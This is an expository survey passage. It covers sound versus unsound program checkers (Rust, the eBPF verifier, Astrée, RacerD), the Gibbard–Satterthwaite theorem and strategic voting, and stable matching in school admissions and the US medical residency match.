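Rust's restrictions do not seem to have slowed programmers down at Google. Changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. The comparison covers changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but teams may still have chosen Rust for different kinds of work.

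### The eBPF verifier: running a stranger's code

Linux lets users add small programs to the kernel through a system called eBPF, for instance to filter network traffic. A faulty program could crash the machine or expose its data. Before Linux runs such a program, a checker called the verifier must establish that it uses memory safely and always finishes. If the verifier can't establish this, Linux doesn't run the program, so a false alarm stops a safe program from running.

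In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 936 reports of rejected programs and reproduced 235 of the rejections. In 191 cases the program had a fault. In the other 44, or 19%, the programmer's code was correct. The compiler caused 18 of these rejections, the computer's setup caused 14 and the verifier itself caused 12. The sample comes mostly from questions and bug reports posted online, so it can't be used to estimate the share of all safe programs that the verifier rejects.

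In one of these cases, the programmer correctly checked that a pointer stayed inside a network packet before using it. The compiler then rearranged the code so that the pointer looked like an ordinary number. The verifier no longer applied the earlier check and rejected the program at a line that contained no error. Error messages are little help with such problems, since the most common message had nine different causes.

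The verifier also sometimes accepts unsafe programs, according to earlier research and security reports cited in *BeePL* (2025). *BeePL* adds that nobody has formally defined the safety the verifier is supposed to enforce. Without such a definition, it is hard to say whether the verifier is sound.

### Declaring what a checker ignores

*In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015), a statement by ten researchers, describes a wider gap between what people expect of checkers and what checkers do. Every realistic tool the researchers knew of for analysing whole programs deliberately ignored something. Many otherwise careful JavaScript checkers, for example, ignore "eval", a command that runs a piece of text as code. The text could contain any instruction, so a sound checker would have to assume that almost anything might happen next, which would make its alarms useless.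 A typical checker instead assumes that "eval" does nothing unless it can work out the text in advance. Yet most large JavaScript programs use the command at least occasionally.

Livshits and colleagues called such a checker "soundy", meaning sound apart from a few well-known omissions. They accepted these omissions but wanted researchers to state them clearly and test how much they matter for the programs being checked, since a guarantee that excludes "eval" is worth little if nearly every program uses it.

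The claim is based on the researchers' own knowledge of the field, and it leaves out checkers that examine one part of a program at a time, such as the type rules of a programming language. Astrée seems to be an exception, since it analyses whole industrial programs and École Normale Supérieure describes it as always sound. The claim and this description can both be true only if the restricted form of C that Astrée accepts does not count as a mainstream language. Excluding programs with difficult features is more honest than accepting them and ignoring those features.

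There seems to be no later survey of whether developers now declare what their checkers miss, and individual cases are mixed. Rust's "unsafe" marks the exact lines where the compiler's guarantee no longer holds, a more precise declaration than Livshits and colleagues asked for. Facebook's engineers openly discuss the faults their checkers miss. But ten years after the statement by Livshits and colleagues, the eBPF verifier still had no formal account of what it was meant to guarantee.

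### A forecast from 2005

In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* (2005), Xie, Naik and colleagues predicted that unsound checkers would become popular first in almost every field. They expected sound checkers to follow where soundness had few drawbacks or where a single missed fault could be catastrophic. They also expected most sound checkers to need some annotations from programmers, because a little extra information can turn an undecidable problem into one that a computer can solve quickly.

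The forecast has held up well. Astrée fits the case where errors would be catastrophic, although it had already succeeded on the A340 when the forecast was made. Rust is a good example of soundness becoming easy to achieve, and its programmers supply the extra information as types. Astrée needs less help than one would expect from the forecast, since its users give only hints.

The forecast was less accurate for security, which Xie and colleagues had listed among the likely fields for sound analysis. Facebook considered a missed security fault serious enough to tolerate many more false alarms, but it judged Zoncolan by the faults people caught and missed, and did not claim to have proved that none remained.

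### What language models change

A language model can help a programmer fix a program that a checker rejects. Zheng and colleagues gave three models 75 faulty eBPF programs to repair, along with either the verifier's original log or a diagnosis from their tool bpfix, which works out where the verifier lost the information it needed. A repair counted only if the verifier accepted it and it passed tests of what the program was supposed to do.

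| Model | Repaired at first try, original log | Repaired at first try, with diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 of 75 | 8 of 75 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 of 75 | 38 of 75 |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 of 75 | 38 of 75 |

With a second attempt, GLM 5.2 repaired 47 programs from the log and 52 from the diagnosis, so a better explanation mattered less once the model could learn from a failure. The strongest models of 2026, none of which was tested, might well do better. The work reduces the time programmers spend rewriting code to satisfy the verifier, but the verifier accepts no more programs than before.

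Accepting more programs requires better proofs. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed a way to supply them for Linux. The Linux verifier tracks ranges and, like interval analysis, often misses relations between variables. When it cannot prove that a program is safe, software outside the kernel would find a proof, and the kernel would only have to check it. The proposal uses conventional software to find the proofs, but a language model could do this instead. The kernel would reject a bad proof, so the worst result would be that a safe program did not run.

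That protection depends on the proof checker. While trying to describe Sun's checker mathematically, researchers found 13 previously unknown bugs in it, some of which could let unsafe programs into the kernel. *Keel* (2026) presents a replacement that its developers proved correct using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Using a language model to sort alarms is riskier. If Astrée raised 467 alarms and a model dismissed those it classified as false, engineers would save a lot of work, but one wrong dismissal would hide a real fault, so the checker and the model together would no longer be sound. Rice's theorem applies to the pair like any other program, so better models can make mistakes rarer but cannot eliminate them for every possible program. The danger disappears if the model has to prove that an alarm is false and a reliable checker confirms the proof. Alarms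 without a proof would still go to a person.

### The theorem, the customers and the deadlines

Astrée's makers did reason from the theorem. According to the École Normale Supérieure, they chose to report every possible error and accept some false alarms because no method can always answer correctly. Airbus's circumstances shaped the rest of the design. According to Mauborgne's *ASTRÉE*, the company could not hire highly trained specialists or investigate many false alarms, and a tool that only hunted for bugs would be of little use on software that had hardly any. Patrick Cousot answered that a checker could be more precise and faster if it specialized in one class of programs.

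Xie and colleagues also cite undecidability to explain why soundness takes a lot of resources. Some kernel developers mention it too. *Slaying the BPF Verifier* (Gattani, 2026) describes Rex, a Rust-based alternative to the verifier. Rex's first version used runtime protection to deal with the halting problem, which made it slower and complicated its design.

Bessey and colleagues don't use any such theory to explain Coverity's choices, though as academics they surely knew it. They write about sales trials, confused programmers and managers' bonuses, and their rule for choosing a method was "If it worked, it was good, and if not, not." Livshits and colleagues likewise give engineering reasons for ignoring parts of a programming language. They believe a checker could in principle handle every feature soundly, but would then be too slow or raise too many false alarms.

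In 2016, a team at Facebook began building a tool to prove that programs were free of data races, which occur when two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. Ten months later, engineers who were about to convert part of the Android app to run several tasks at once asked the team for help. The team had planned to launch in another year, but the engineers could not wait that long. So the team gave up on proving that no races remained and quickly built RacerD, a checker designed to produce useful reports and miss few races.

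The team later proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealized version of RacerD raises no false alarms. In the year to March 2018, programmers fixed more than 2,500 of the races it reported, about half the total. Facebook knew of only three races in the Android app that RacerD had missed over the same year, all because of errors in the checker's own code.

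## Deciding what a voting rule gives up to limit strategic voting

A voting rule depends on information that only the voters have, and they can report it falsely. Suppose nine people choose between A, B and C by plurality, where each person names one option and the one with the most votes wins. Their true preferences are:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
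| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes, and the two people who prefer C get their last choice. If those two vote for B instead, B wins by five votes to four and they get their second choice.

Researchers call this manipulation or strategic voting. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. Here two people had to switch together, but sometimes one is enough. If one of the two had truly liked B best, A and B would have tied with four votes each. With ties broken alphabetically, A would win, but C's one remaining supporter could make B win by switching.

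Such strategic voting is not obviously harmful. In a straight contest B would beat A by five to four and C by seven to two, so the dishonest votes arguably produced a better winner. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, take this objection seriously but list several ways strategic voting can do harm. A popular candidate can lose because everyone expects it to lose, and the result then hides how popular it was. Well-informed voters get more influence than others, and people waste effort guessing how everyone else will vote.

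### The theorem and its premises

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a conjecture that no voting system can rule out strategic voting, apart from trivial systems and those that use chance. Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that meets five premises:

- At least three options can win.
- The rule always picks exactly one winner.
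- Chance plays no part.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- The rule only picks an option, and no money changes hands.

Every such rule is either open to manipulation or dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter always gets their first choice among the options that can win. The theorem applies only when at least three options can win, so adding a third name that never wins does not bring a rule within it. The theorem covers any procedure that turns rankings into a single choice, and researchers have applied it to search engines that combine several rankings and to people's feedback on language models.

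### A proof for two voters

The following proof covers two voters and three options. An inductive argument by Svensson extends the two-voter case to any number of voters, according to *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011). Suppose a rule is strategy-proof and A, B and C can each win.

1. A winner keeps winning unless some voter moves a rival from below it to above it. Suppose instead that X wins, the voters change their rankings without any such move, and X loses. If they change their ballots one at a time, some single change must replace X with another option, Y. If that voter's new ranking has X above Y, someone who truly held the new ranking would gain by reporting the old one. If the new ranking has Y above X, so did the old one, and someone who truly held the old ranking would gain by reporting the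 new one. Either way, the rule is not strategy-proof. Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, proves this step for any number of voters.

2. If both voters prefer X to Y, then Y cannot win. X wins for some pair of ballots, and by step 1 it still wins if both voters move it to the top. So X wins whenever both rank it first. Now suppose Y won although both voters preferred X. Let them move X to first place and Y to second. No rival has moved from below Y to above it, so Y should still win, but X must win because both rank it first.

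3. One voter controls one option. Let voter 1 rank the options A, B, C and voter 2 rank them B, A, C. C cannot win, because both prefer B. Suppose A wins. If voter 2 now reports B, C, A, then B cannot win, or voter 2 would have gained by misreporting, and C still cannot win. So A wins even though voter 2 ranks it last. By step 1, A wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first, whatever voter 2 reports. If B had won at the start, the same argument would have given voter 2 this power over B.

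4. That voter controls every option. Let voter 1 rank them B, C, A and voter 2 rank them C, B, A. If C won, then by step 3 voter 2 could always make C win by ranking it first. But voter 1 can always make A win by ranking it first, and they cannot both succeed. So B wins, and voter 1 controls B as well. The same argument works for C, so voter 1 is a dictator.

### Two options, or several winners

A majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. But somebody has to choose which two options reach the ballot, and if the voters choose them in an earlier round, they can vote strategically in that round.

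A rule can also return a set of winners. Conitzer and Walsh report that some such rules are strategy-proof, given certain assumptions about how voters compare sets. But most elections need a single winner, and the theorem applies again if any fixed method is used to choose one from the set.

### Voting on a temperature

Suppose five people share an office and their ideal temperatures are 17, 18, 20, 23 and 25 degrees. If they set the thermostat to the average of what they report, honest reports give 20.6. The person who wants 23 can do better by reporting 35:

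(17 + 18 + 20 + 35 + 25) / 5 = 23

The others have similar reasons to exaggerate, so the reports soon tell nobody much about what people want.

If they set the thermostat to the median (the middle report), it goes to 20. The person who wants 23 gains nothing by reporting 35, because the median is still 20. Reporting 19 would lower the median to 19, which is worse for them. By misreporting, a person on either side of the median can only leave it unchanged or move it further from what they want, and the person at the median already has their ideal.

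This works if preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The median option would then also win a majority vote against any other option. If the five people voted between 20 and any other temperature, at least three would choose 20.

In 1980 Hervé Moulin showed that designers can vary the median rule by adding fixed votes of their own. If the building's owner adds two permanent votes for 16 to save heat, the median of the seven votes is 18. The rule is still strategy-proof, because the fixed votes have the same effect as two more people who always vote for 16.

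The designer has assumed that voters' preferences are single-peaked but can't make them so. Suppose the person who wants 25 would rather have 18, with a sweater, than a lukewarm 20. By reporting 10, they move the median to 18 and get a result they prefer. The organizers could reject any ranking that isn't single-peaked, but Conitzer and Walsh point out that this only forces such voters to misreport their preferences.

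In *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) consider single-peaked preferences natural when people vote on a number. Endriss gives the legal drinking age as an example, and suggests that traditional political parties on a left–right scale may also fit. The guarantee is harder to extend to options that differ in several ways. With two or more dimensions, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so there may be no option that beats every other, as the median does in one dimension.

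### Charging people for their influence

A voting rule can use payments to discourage exaggeration. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person reports how much money each option is worth to them. The group picks the option with the highest total, and each person pays an amount equal to the loss their report causes the others.

Suppose three neighbours are choosing what to build on a shared plot:

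| | Playground | Garden | Workshop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Cleo | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 80 | 40 |

The garden wins. Without Ben, the playground would have won by 50 to 40, so Ben's report costs the other two 10 and Ben pays 10. Ana and Cleo pay nothing, because the garden would have won without either of them.

Ana would prefer the playground, which is worth 50 to her, and could get it by claiming that it is worth 81. But she would then have to pay 60, the garden's combined worth to Ben and Cleo, who would lose it. If she is honest, she gets the garden, which is worth 20 to her, and pays nothing.

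To see why this holds in general, let *x* be the chosen option and *v*ᵢ(*x*) its value to person *i*. After paying, person *i* is left with

*v*ᵢ(*x*) + (the value of *x* to everyone else) − (the most the others could have had without *i*)

Person *i* cannot affect the last term. The first two add up to the group's total value, which the mechanism maximizes if *i* reports honestly. The theorem assumes that preferences over outcomes are unrestricted. It no longer applies because the outcome now includes a payment, and everybody prefers to pay less.

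The mechanism has a budget problem, because returning Ben's 10 to the neighbours in a way that depends on their reports could reward them for lying. Suppose they split it equally, so that each receives about 3.30. Ana could then claim that the playground is worth 59 to her. The garden would still win, but Ben's payment would rise to 19 and Ana's share to about 6.30. So the group has to give the money to outsiders or waste it. Economists later proved that if people may value the options in any way, no mechanism of this kind can always both choose the most valuable option and balance its budget.

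In trade, the mechanism pays out more than it collects. If a seller values a painting at 10 and a buyer at 30, the mechanism charges the buyer 10 and pays the seller 30, so somebody else must supply the missing 20. The mechanism also measures benefit in money, which gives rich people more influence. That may be acceptable in an auction, but few people would accept it in an election.

### Leaving the choice partly to chance

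*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes two strategy-proof rules that use chance. Random dictatorship draws one ballot from a hat and picks its first choice. The other draws two options from a hat and holds a majority vote between them, using the ballots already cast.

For the nine voters at the start of this section, the two rules give very different chances of winning:

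| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random dictatorship | 4/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Under random dictatorship, a supporter of C who votes for B only moves some of C's chance of winning to B, which they like less. Under the random-pair rule, a false ranking can change the result only by making the drawn option that the voter likes less win. A wins under plurality but has no chance under the random-pair rule, because a majority prefers each of the other options to A.

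Gibbard proved that if voters rank the options without ties, every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules of two types: those in which only one voter's ballot counts, and those in which only two fixed options can win. If a rule must also never pick an option when everyone prefers the same alternative, only random dictatorship is left. The random-pair rule violates this requirement because it can draw two options that everyone ranks below a third.

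Random dictatorship has a different weakness, which is that it ignores compromises. Suppose one voter values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 9 and 10. Drawing a ballot at random and electing its top choice gives each voter an average of 5, although B would give both 9. Gibbard called such schemes "unattractive" and regarded his result as another impossibility theorem, but Conitzer and Walsh describe some of these rules as perhaps not entirely unreasonable.

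### Making manipulation hard to work out

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed accepting that manipulation is possible but making it too hard to calculate. They first showed that many common rules offer no such protection. Under plurality and several rules that use full rankings, a voter who knows everyone else's ballots can put the candidate they want to elect at the top, then fill each lower place with any candidate who can go there without beating that candidate. If no remaining candidate can fill a place, no ballot will elect the voter's choice.

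They then found a rule that resists it. A candidate's score is the number of head-to-head contests they win, and the rule breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each candidate defeated. Chess federations use a similar tie-break. Ranking one candidate above another can now accidentally help a third, because it changes how much the third candidate's wins over them count in the tie-break. Even for a voter who knows how everyone else will vote, finding a successful manipulation is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved a similar result for the single transferable vote, which is used in real elections. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers each of those votes to the voter's next choice.

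These proofs concern the hardest cases and assume that the number of candidates can grow. With three candidates there are only six possible rankings, so a voter can try them all. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) reports experiments with random votes in which a computer easily found manipulations with as many as 128 candidates. The time needed grew exponentially, but much more slowly than the worst-case analysis had suggested.

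Researchers can make a voting rule harder to manipulate by combining it with another, for example by adding a knockout round before the main count. Conitzer and Walsh warn that all results showing a rule is hard to manipulate may give a false sense of security, because manipulators may never encounter the hard cases. The protection also often disappears when preferences are single-peaked.

### Are manipulable elections freak cases?

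The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves only that each voting rule it covers has at least one set of preferences under which somebody can gain by lying. A critic could therefore call strict strategy-proofness a strawman, because a well-designed rule might have so few of these cases that nobody needs the guarantee.

Later researchers tested this by asking how often a manipulation would exist if every voter picked a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. The answer depends on how far the rule is from one that nobody can manipulate. They measured this distance as ε, the smallest share of possible elections whose winner would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship or a contest between only two options.

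For three options and *n* voters, Friedgut and colleagues proved that if a randomly chosen voter reports a random ranking, the chance that this voter gains is at least

*C* ε⁶ / *n*

where *C* is a fixed but extremely small number. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more options for rules that treat all options alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that restriction. Real rules sometimes need the more general version, for instance when an ineligible candidate is still on the ballot. In 2010 a dead man received 828 votes for the New York State Senate.

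These results partly answer the objection that manipulable elections are freak cases. The guaranteed minimum share of manipulable elections shrinks as the numbers of voters and options grow, but only polynomially. No rule can make the share shrink exponentially unless it is close to a dictatorship or a two-option vote. The results also weaken the case for relying on computational hardness to deter manipulation. A voter who can gain by lying may be able to find a lie that works by trying random changes to their ranking, without solving the hard problem in general. Friedgut and colleagues note, however, that most voters might still be unable to find a manipulation.

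The guaranteed shares themselves are tiny. The bound that Mossel and Rácz proved for the share of manipulable elections is

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ *n*⁶⁷ *k*¹⁶⁶)

for *k* options. With nine voters and three options, that is less than one in 10¹⁸⁰. Mossel and Rácz made no attempt to find the best possible figure, and the true shares are surely far larger, but nobody should read "non-negligible" in these papers as "common".

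Results about particular rules are more informative. Under plurality, a single voter can change the result only if it is nearly tied. In random elections with *n* voters, the share of near ties falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so for a million voters it is on the order of one in a thousand. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer found that √*n* is also the threshold for the size of a group that can change the outcome by voting strategically, under a very wide class of rules and some assumptions about how votes vary. In an electorate of a million, a group much smaller than 1,000 almost never can, while a much larger group almost always can.

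All the general bounds assume that voters rank the options at random, with every ranking equally likely, which is true of no real electorate. Random voters split almost evenly between the options, so close results are more common in the model than in most real elections, where a single voter probably has fewer chances to manipulate. But real voters form blocs with similar preferences, like the two supporters of C, and a bloc can change a result that no single member could. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no such theorem could hold for every pattern of preferences, since one can imagine an electorate whose preferences never allow manipulation. Finding out how much strategic voting occurs requires studying real voters.

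### How often people vote strategically

Britain elects its members of parliament by plurality. Fieldhouse and Fisher (2026), in *From strategic voters to strategic options*, used surveys from the 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2024 general elections that asked people how much they liked each party and how likely each was to win locally. They counted a vote as strategic if the voter passed over their favourite party for one better placed to defeat a party they liked less. A typical case would be a Green supporter who votes Labour to stop the Conservatives.

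By this measure, 10.9% of votes over the four elections were strategic, and the share rose from 6.5% in 2015 to 14.7% in 2024. Earlier studies of plurality elections had mostly put the share between 5% and 20%. Most people had no reason to vote strategically, often because their favourite party was already the likely winner. Before the election, 28% had a suitable alternative, and only 39% of those voters chose it.

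The figure depends on how researchers measure it. When Fieldhouse and Fisher looked only at the three leading parties in each constituency, as many earlier studies had done, they found 5.7% instead of 10.9%, because nearly half of all strategic voters preferred the Greens. The Electoral Reform Society's *A System Out of Step* reports that one in three voters, when asked directly, said they had voted tactically in 2024, more than double Fieldhouse and Fisher's figure for that year. The society campaigns to replace plurality voting, but voters' own accounts are also unreliable. Only 36% of the people Fieldhouse and Fisher counted as strategic said that their real favourite had no chance, and many said they had voted for the "best party".

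Knowing how others have voted can change how people vote. In Peru's 2026 presidential election, a logistical failure delayed voting at some polling stations by a day, until after officials had published partial results. Plaza (2026), in *Voting When You Already Know the Results*, found that these late voters concentrated their votes about 57% more than comparable voters who lacked this information. At least in the centre, they seem to have moved to the strongest candidate among those with similar politics, and not simply to the national leader.

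A designer could also relax the premise about what voters know. A strategy-proof rule must make honesty the best choice even for someone who knows exactly how everyone else will vote, and real voters know much less. Endriss reports that under the veto rule, where the option that the fewest people rank last wins, voters who know only which option is currently winning have no safe way to gain by lying. Researchers have found few results like this, and a designer who relied on one would have to keep opinion polls from revealing more than the current winner.

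Letting people rank several options on the ballot can also reduce the need for strategy. If the nine voters at the start had used a rule that eliminated C and passed its two votes to B, B would have won without anybody lying. The theorem implies that this rule would still be manipulable under other preferences, but such cases may come up less often. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025) studied an election in which parties below a minimum share of the vote won no seats. Most survey participants had voted for their favourite party. Answers from the rest suggested that letting voters rank more parties would limit the need for strategic voting.

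Eggers and Vivyan found in *Who votes more strategically?* that in recent British elections, older people voted more strategically than younger people, and richer people more than poorer people. A rule that rewards strategic voting therefore gives some groups more influence than others, which is one of the problems Conitzer and Walsh warned about.

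## Trade-offs made in school admissions, medical matching and course allocation

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may rank the outcomes in any order. When a city assigns children to schools, an outcome is a complete list of who goes where. Most families care only about their own child's place, so they are indifferent between any two lists that give the child the same school. Many of the rankings that the proof needs therefore never occur, and some useful rules are strategy-proof. One lets students choose in an order set by lottery, each taking their favourite remaining place.

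That rule is also efficient, meaning that no other assignment would make some students better off without making others worse off. But it ignores schools' preferences and any special claim a child has to a school, such as living nearby. When these matter, designers usually look for a stable matching, in which no participant and institution would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Stability can conflict with both efficiency and strategy-proofness.

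### Three students and three schools

Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003) show the conflict with efficiency in a small example, which they credit to the economist Alvin Roth. Three students apply to three schools, each with one place. Each school ranks the students by priority, which in real cities depends on factors such as distance and siblings.

| | Order, highest first |
| --- | --- |
| Student 1 prefers | *s*₂, *s*₁, *s*₃ |
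| Student 2 prefers | *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ |
| Student 3 prefers | *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ |
| *s*₁ gives priority to | 1, 3, 2 |
| *s*₂ gives priority to | 2, 1, 3 |
| *s*₃ gives priority to | 2, 1, 3 |

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method called deferred acceptance in 1962. Students apply to schools in order of preference, and every acceptance is provisional until the end:

1. Student 1 applies to *s*₂, and students 2 and 3 apply to *s*₁. School *s*₁ keeps student 3 and rejects student 2.
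2. Student 2 applies to *s*₂, which drops student 1 to make room.
3. Student 1 applies to *s*₁, which drops student 3.
4. Student 3 applies to *s*₂, which rejects them in favour of student 2.
5. Student 3 applies to *s*₃ and gets the place.

So student 1 goes to *s*₁, student 2 to *s*₂ and student 3 to *s*₃. The result is stable, because any school that a student prefers to their own has already turned them down for someone with higher priority. But students 1 and 2 each have their second choice, and swapping would give both their first. The swap would leave student 3 at *s*₃ but make the matching unstable, because student 2 would take the place at *s*₁, which student 3 wants and has higher priority for. Gale and Shapley proved that every student does at least as well under this method as in any other stable matching, so no stable rule could have given student 1 or student 2 a better place.

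A method called top trading cycles makes the swap. An arrow runs from each student to their favourite school, and from each school to the student with the highest priority there. Here the arrows form a loop, from student 1 to *s*₂, to student 2, to *s*₁ and back to student 1. Each student in a loop gets a place at the school their arrow points to and leaves, and the process repeats with the students and places that remain. Students 1 and 2 get their first choices, and student 3 gets *s*₃. The result is always efficient, because students who leave in the first round have their favourite school, and those who leave later could do better only by taking a place from someone who left earlier.

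Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles are both strategy-proof for students. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez argue that the choice between them depends on what a priority means. If it entitles a student to a place ahead of anyone lower on the list, the city should use deferred acceptance. If it only gives the student a better chance, which they may trade for a place elsewhere, top trading cycles is the better choice because it leaves no students who would all gain by swapping places.

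### Roth's impossibility theorem

In many markets, the institutions also have preferences and can misreport them. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no rule can both always produce a stable matching and make honest reporting the best choice for everyone on both sides.

A smaller example than Roth's shows why. Ada and Max are doctors applying to two hospitals, North and South. Ada prefers North and Max prefers South, but North prefers Max and South prefers Ada. There are two stable matchings, one that gives both doctors their first choice and one that gives both hospitals theirs. If the rule picks the matching the hospitals prefer, Ada can list only North, as if she would rather be unemployed than work at South, and the only stable matching left is the one the doctors prefer. If the rule picks the doctors' preferred matching instead, North can gain by listing only Max.

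Roth also showed that a designer who gives up stability can have a rule that is both efficient and strategy-proof, for instance by letting one side choose in turn. If the rule must be stable, deferred acceptance makes honesty safe for whichever side applies. Roth recommended protecting individuals and leaving the incentive to lie with institutions, whose preferences are more regular and easier to check. For example, a college that ranks applicants by exam results can't easily lie about its ranking. Protecting institutions instead is often impossible, because Roth (1985) proved that no stable rule makes honesty the best choice for colleges, which each admit many students.

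### The US medical match

About 20,000 new American doctors a year get their first jobs through a central matching program. It began in the early 1950s, after hospitals and students had been signing contracts up to two years before the job started. In the mid-1990s, students began to suspect that the program's algorithm favoured hospitals and that applicants could gain by misreporting their preferences. The program's board commissioned a new algorithm, in which applicants propose matches to hospitals. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) describes its design.

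The theory did not quite fit this market, because about 4% of applicants apply as couples who want jobs near each other, and some jobs require the applicant to find a separate position for the first year. Roth and Peranson (1997), in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, list five theorems about simple markets, including the one showing that applicants can safely report their true preferences. They warn that all five can fail in this market, where a stable matching may not even exist.

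The designers therefore measured how much this mattered. They took the preference lists from five past matches, cut every applicant's list just above the job that person had received, and ran the match again. They then restored the lists of everyone who hadn't improved and repeated the process until the number stopped falling. This gave an upper limit on how many applicants could have gained by shortening their own list:

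| | 1987 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old algorithm | 12 | 22 | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| New algorithm | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Even nine applicants are fewer than one in 2,000, and they would have needed to know exactly where to cut their lists, because cutting one job too many would have left them without a job.

The submitted lists might already have been dishonest, which would hide opportunities to gain by misreporting. Roth and Peranson therefore simulated markets in which they knew the true preferences. When more than 10,000 applicants each rank 15 jobs, fewer than one in 1,000 get a different job if the hospitals apply instead of the applicants. If applicants could interview everywhere, that share would grow with the market. Misreporting rarely helps in the real match because the market is large and nobody has time for many interviews.

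Changing the algorithm also affected fewer than one applicant in 1,000. The theory had correctly predicted that most of them would gain, and the board chose the new algorithm for their sake. Roth and Peranson compare the theory to the physics of a suspension bridge, which predicts the curve of the cables but not how the steel will age or the soil will shift.

Nobody in this dispute proposed giving up stability. Several regions of Britain's National Health Service had tried matching doctors with unstable algorithms, and most of these failed. An unstable algorithm can leave a doctor and a hospital who prefer each other to their assigned matches, which gives them a reason to make their own arrangement. Once enough of them do, the central match stops working.

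### Boston's families and the old rule

Under Boston's old school assignment rule, each school began by giving places to the children who had ranked it first, in order of priority, and those decisions were final. Schools then filled any remaining places from second choices, and so on. A child who missed their first choice could therefore lose a place at their second choice to children who had lower priority there but had ranked it first.

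Families who ranked schools honestly therefore took a risk. The city's own guide told parents to "consider choosing less popular schools", and a parents' group in the west of the city advised members to pick a safe second choice. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) found signs that many parents followed such advice. For example, the Lyndon elementary school had 50 places, and in the 2001–02 school year 151 families ranked it first and only 45 ranked it second.

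Those 45 had wasted their second choice, since first-choice applicants were certain to fill the school. Researchers usually can't identify bad strategy without knowing what a family really wants, but this mistake is visible in the lists. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 ranked two oversubscribed schools first and second, and 782 of these got no place at any school they had listed. For 63 of them, deleting the second school would have been enough to get a place. That number is small, but it counts only one kind of mistake and one way of correcting it.

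In July 2005 Boston's school committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance. According to Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, who had advised the city, a critical argument for the change was fairness to families who did not know how to play the old system. They believe it was the first time a public body had treated strategy-proofness as a matter of equal access. The theory's main contribution was two strategy-proof replacements, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. No impossibility theorem forced the city to drop the old rule. City officials argued against top trading cycles because they thought families should not be able to trade some priorities, such as the one for having a sibling at a school. New Orleans adopted top trading cycles in 2012 but replaced it with deferred acceptance a year later.

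Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda later pointed out one real advantage of the old rule. A family that badly wanted a popular school could gamble its first choice on it, while a family with only a slight preference would list a safer school first, so the places could go to those who cared most. Deferred acceptance uses only the order of each list, so it treats strong and slight preferences alike. However, the old rule could distinguish between them well only if families understood the gamble.

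### What strategy-proofness cost in New York

New York replaced its high school admissions system for the 2003–04 school year, when more than 90,000 students were applying. Unlike in Boston, many of the schools ranked applicants themselves, and some had been concealing seats. The deputy chancellor described a school that planned to take 100 new students, declared 40 seats and filled the other 60 privately. The city needed a stable matching to remove most of the schools' incentive to conceal seats.

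The city's advisers describe their choices in Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, and cite an impossibility theorem to explain one of them. Because no stable rule is strategy-proof for schools, they wrote, "there is no way to completely satisfy the two competing design objectives", and they chose to make the rule strategy-proof for students. Families then had no need to strategize, and the city got honest information about which schools they wanted.

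Existing theory gave the advisers less help with ties. Many schools did not distinguish between large groups of applicants, so the city had to rank those applicants by lottery. Officials thought it fairer to give each student a separate lottery number at each school. The advisers suspected that a single number per student would work better, but officials were not convinced until they saw both methods run on the first year's applications. In a later comparison using 2006–07 data, about 32,100 students got their first choice with a single number, compared with about 29,850 with separate numbers.

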